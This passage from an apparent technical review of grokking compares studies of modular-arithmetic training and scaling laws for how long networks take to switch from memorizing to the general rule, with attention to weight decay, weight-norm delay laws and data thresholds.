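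Training time as well as storage capacity limited what the networks memorized, because each run lasted at most 100 passes over the data. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to n, the exponent for random pixels became 0.54 to 0.93, although the networks and images were the same. The boundary they measured therefore depends partly on how fast a network memorizes. Measuring t_x over a grid of widths and task numbers would have the same problem, even with the learning rates set correctly, unless the runs were long enough to distinguish slow memorization from too little capacity.

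## Grokking: how the time scales when the general solution comes second

In grokking, a network memorizes its training set first and learns the general rule much later. The usual task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of p = 113, for example, 60 + 70 gives 17. There are p² = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Researchers train the network on a fraction f of them and test it on the rest. The network can answer nearly all the training pairs correctly within a few hundred steps while still getting most of the test pairs wrong. It learns to answer the test pairs too, often thousands of steps later.

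Both strategies fit the training pairs, so the loss gap ΔL is close to zero and cannot drive the switch, but they need different amounts of the network. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) shows that 2p − 2 hidden units with complex-valued weights can represent the rule, using waves of different frequencies. Memorizing every pair in its own unit takes p² units. At p = 113, that is 224 units against 12,769. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours the rule, which needs fewer units. Each extra training pair gives the network more to memorize but does not make the rule more complicated, so more data should make the switch happen earlier. Extra tasks delay the switch in in-context learning, because there memorizing is the later strategy.

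Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 and found that the training time needed to generalize rises steeply as the training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues (2023) described a critical dataset size, below which training favors memorizing over the general solution. A network that has already learned the general solution can go back to memorizing if it continues training on a set smaller than the critical size.

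### Data matter more than width

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied data, width, learning rate and weight decay together. The sweep had 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, covering addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. It used widths of 128, 256 and 512, four values of f from 0.3 to 0.97, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and four weight decays from 0.1 to 3. Each configuration had one run of up to 150,000 steps. Kataria recorded the first step, counted from the start of training, at which test accuracy exceeded 95%. Training diverged in 28 runs, 297 runs switched, and 59 never did. For the runs that switched, the best fit was

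T ∝ H^(−0.27) · f^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · r^(−0.64)

where η is the learning rate. The formula explains 73% of the variance in log T.

Doubling f divides the time by 2^2.04, or 4.1, while doubling H divides it by only 2^0.27, or 1.2. Halving the time therefore takes about 40% more data or a network 13 times as wide. The data exponent was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12), and it stayed between −2.15 and −1.88 when Kataria varied the required test accuracy from 85% to 99%.

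The exponent for width is much less certain. It comes from only three widths and has a standard error of 0.10, so doubling the width could save from about 5% to 28% of the training steps. All widths also used the same learning rates, which may have given the wider networks larger effective updates. Even if the exponent is right, going from 128 to 512 units saves 31% of the steps but multiplies the total compute by 11.

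Kataria included the 59 unfinished runs in a separate survival model. The model puts 71% of comparable pairs of runs in the right order, and its coefficients have the same signs as those of the power law. The power law's exponents could still change in size if it accounted for the unfinished runs. This matters most for weight decay, because fewer than 60% of runs switched at r = 0.1, compared with nearly all at r = 1 or above. Leaving out the slowest runs at low weight decay makes the exponent look closer to zero than it is.

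Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, the memorizing solution is stable and training never leaves it. But when one configuration was repeated with r = 0.1, all five seeds switched to the general solution, after about 13,000 steps on average. A long delay therefore explains the runs that ended without switching at least as well as a permanently stable memorizing solution does.

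### A delay set by shrinking weights

Kataria tracked the size of the weights in 14 runs with a clear delay, and in every one the weights shrank between memorization and the switch. Three papers from one research group try to turn this shrinkage into a law. Once the network has memorized its training set, the gradient of the loss is small, and weight decay multiplies every weight by about 1 − ηr at each step. The sum of the squared weights, V, then shrinks as e^(−2ηrt). If the network generalizes when V falls from V_mem, its value at memorization, to some threshold V*, the delay is

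T − T_mem = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2ηr)

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a law of this form, up to a constant factor. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (both Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor κ to the denominator, because AdamW's own updates partly counteract the shrinkage, and reports a measured κ of about 0.25 in one-layer transformers. With this κ, η = 0.001, r = 1, V_mem = 11,800 and V* = 2,500, the law gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

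After calibrating the law at this one setting, they predicted 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays differed by a factor of up to 41, and the average error was 18%, about the same as the variation between seeds. The law did worse when p changed, with an error of about 70% at p = 53. The value of κ also depends on how one fits the shrinkage. At the same learning rate and weight decay, V shrinks by 0.14% per step in the norm-separation paper and by about 0.05% here, partly because that paper's fitted curve levels off above zero.

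Experiments that interfere with the shrinkage support its role. In the first-passage study, Truong and colleagues took six networks and either held V constant after memorization or turned off weight decay. None of the six generalized within 30,000 steps, while all three unaltered networks did. But shrinking the weights is not enough. When the researchers multiplied every weight by 0.9 at the moment of memorization, V fell by 19%. According to the law, the switch should then have come about 420 steps earlier. Instead it came 80 steps later, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. Scaling all the weights equally hardly changes which answers the network gives, so the weights also have to change direction, which takes time.

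Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the weights at a chosen size for the rest of training. They first let networks train freely and found that the weight norm, √V, was nearly the same at the switch for different amounts of data. They then held the norm at ρ times this value and found that

T ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

so a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time. At p = 59 and a learning rate of 0.001, the switch came after 4,077 steps with ρ = 1 and after 13,426 with ρ = 1.15. Above ρ = 1.25 the time grew more slowly than the formula implies. The networks with a frozen norm in the first-passage study might therefore have generalized in a longer run.

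The exponential law and the inverse law are compatible. Progress towards the rule is very slow at a high norm and speeds up as weight decay lowers the norm, so the time depends mainly on how quickly the norm falls, which ηr sets. When the norm cannot fall, the learning rate matters less. Raising it eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, which corresponds to exponents between −0.25 and −0.57, rather than the −1 expected when the weights shrink freely.

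The exponential law also depends on the architecture. The rate was about 15, rather than 7.5, in a small attention model without layer normalization, an operation that rescales the signals inside a network. With layer normalization, the overall size of most weights no longer affects the output much, and holding the norm fixed had only a weak effect.

### Why the weight-decay exponents differ

The delay law gives an exponent of −1 for weight decay if κ and the ratio V_mem/V* stay fixed. The published fits range from −0.64 to −1.26.

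| Study | Weight decays | Exponent for weight decay | Exponent for learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Truong and colleagues, norm separation | 0.1 to 1 | −0.78 from the start, about −1.1 from memorization | −1.6 |
| Truong and colleagues, first passage | up to 2 | −1.26 | −1.02 |

(The norm-separation exponents compare the two ends of each sweep.)

Much of the disagreement comes from whether time is measured from the start of training or from memorization. In the norm-separation study, the time from the start of training fell from 12,700 steps at r = 0.1 to 2,100 at r = 1, a sixfold drop instead of the tenfold drop the inverse law predicts. Truong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a change in the norm ratio, but under their formula that change only reduces the expected drop to 8.5-fold. Memorization time explains more of the shortfall. Their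 norm-adjusted delays imply that memorization took about 600 steps at r = 0.1 and 1,100 at r = 1. Subtracting these times leaves delays of roughly 12,100 and 1,000 steps, which give an exponent of about −1.1.

Kataria also measures time from the start of training, and some networks generalized within 300 to 400 steps, so memorization could be a large part of the total. This and the missing slow runs pull the exponent towards zero. The range of data has a smaller effect. Kataria found that weight decay matters less when f is high, and the sweep included training on up to 97% of the pairs (f = 0.97), while the other two studies used 50% and 40%.

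The exponent of −1.26 ± 0.21 hardly conflicts with −1. Memorization took only about 200 steps at r = 1 in that study, so the choice of starting point matters little. The median time fell from 45,550 steps at r = 0.097 to 1,400 at r = 2, an average exponent of −1.15. At r = 2, κ was 0.51, about twice its usual value, so the weights shrank faster than they would under the law with a fixed κ. Including that end of the range in the fit therefore makes the slope steeper.

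The inverse law also breaks down when weight decay is too strong, at a strength that varies between set-ups. In the norm-separation study, only three of ten seeds generalized at r = 2, and those three took more than 40,000 steps on average. Weight decay had kept the weights small from the start, so there was no large memorizing solution to shrink. A single power law fitted to data that included r = 2 would have had little meaning.

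The learning-rate exponents vary even more. Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the time against 1/η and took its R² of 0.92 as support for the inverse law. But the line gives a negative time at their highest learning rate. Raising the learning rate 20-fold cut the time from 100,350 steps to 840, which implies an exponent of −1.6 rather than −1.

### The same law with fixed and learned features

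Even an exponent of exactly −1 would not show how a network comes to generalize. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive the inverse law for networks that learn features. Weight decay leaves a small error after the network has fitted the training data. This error is proportionally largest in the components that the network's features represent worst. The error then strengthens the features that the rule needs, over a time proportional to 1/(ηr). The researchers trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The time to generalize followed the inverse law in both types of network.

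In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove the same dependence on weight decay for ridge regression, whose features never change. When there are more features than training examples, the data don't determine the weights in some directions. The random starting weights in those directions don't affect predictions on the training data, but they make predictions for new examples worse. Only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηr at each step. Reducing them a hundredfold takes about ln(100)/(ηr) steps, or 4,600 when ηr = 0.001.

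Pracher and colleagues therefore point out that such timing cannot distinguish learned features from fixed ones, because if weight decay drives everything that happens after memorization, 1/(ηr) is the natural unit of time for any mechanism. Similarly, two accounts of in-context learning can give the same exponent for t_x against K if the same slow process limits both.

In a more direct test, Pracher and colleagues examined the features themselves by tracking the kernel from the spectral account during training. The kernel cannot change in ridge regression. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, however, wave-like patterns in the kernel kept getting stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time.

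### How much data the rule needs

Tian derives a scaling law for the amount of data instead of the time. In this theory, each hidden unit learns a feature by climbing to a local maximum of an energy function, which depends on the training pairs. For modular addition, the maxima that correspond to the general rule survive if the number of training pairs n is at least about

p log p

up to a constant factor. The required fraction of all pairs therefore falls as (log p)/p. Going from p = 23 to p = 127 reduces it by about 72%. Tian's experiments, averaged over 20 seeds, closely followed this boundary.

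This threshold means that Kataria's power law cannot hold for very small training sets. The formula f^(−2.04) gives a finite time for every f above zero, but if the general features do not survive, the network may never generalize. The time should therefore rise more steeply than the power law as f approaches the threshold. Near the threshold, a higher learning rate can also prevent the switch instead of bringing it forward. With 20% of the pairs at p = 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the general rule, but 0.005 led to a solution that did not generalize.

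The threshold also helps explain why the delay falls more slowly with n when data are added by raising p than when p is fixed. In the norm-separation study, f stayed at 0.5 while p rose from 53 to 127. The number of training pairs grew 5.7 times, and the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. This gives an exponent for n of only −0.73, compared with Kataria's −2.04 at fixed p. But the amount of data needed also grows with p. Measured as a multiple of p log p, the data only doubled, and the exponent becomes −1.9. In the first-passage study, the median time fell from 8,100 steps at p = 53 to 2,600 at p = 113, and the same calculation gives −1.95. These figures compare only the ends of each sweep, and other functions of p might work as well. Still, they suggest that the time depends on how far the data exceed the threshold, not on n alone.

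### Which accounts carry over

The Bayesian account explains why the network ends up using the general rule, but not why it memorizes first. Both strategies fit the training data, and with enough data the rule is simpler, so an ideal learner would choose it from the start. The account does imply a critical dataset size above which the rule is simpler, because memorizing becomes more complex with every added pair while the rule does not.

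Running out of storage is unlikely to cause the switch. The answers to all of Kataria's training pairs take at most about 84,000 bits, and the largest networks had 960,000 weights. The smallest had about 100,000 and may have been close to full. If lack of space forced networks to stop memorizing, wider ones should have switched later, but they switched slightly earlier. The capacity account also describes a limit on memorizing, whereas the data threshold in grokking limits the general rule.

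The general outline of the kinetic account fits grokking well. The network memorizes quickly and learns the rule slowly, and weight decay then weakens whatever is no longer needed. Nguyen and Reddy explain the loss of copying in item-label classification in much the same way. But their law for memorization time, K^0.7, has no equivalent in grokking, because the later strategy, the general rule, does not grow with the training set. Explaining the exponent of −2.04 would require a separate theory of how quickly the rule forms.

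In the spectral account, components with small eigenvalues are still learned last, but now they include those of the general rule. These start with small eigenvalues because an untrained network's features represent modular addition poorly. Ridge regression can generalize late even with fixed eigenvalues, as weight decay removes the random starting weights. In the networks of Pracher and colleagues, the eigenvalues change after memorization, so one cannot use the rates at the start of training to predict when the network will generalize.
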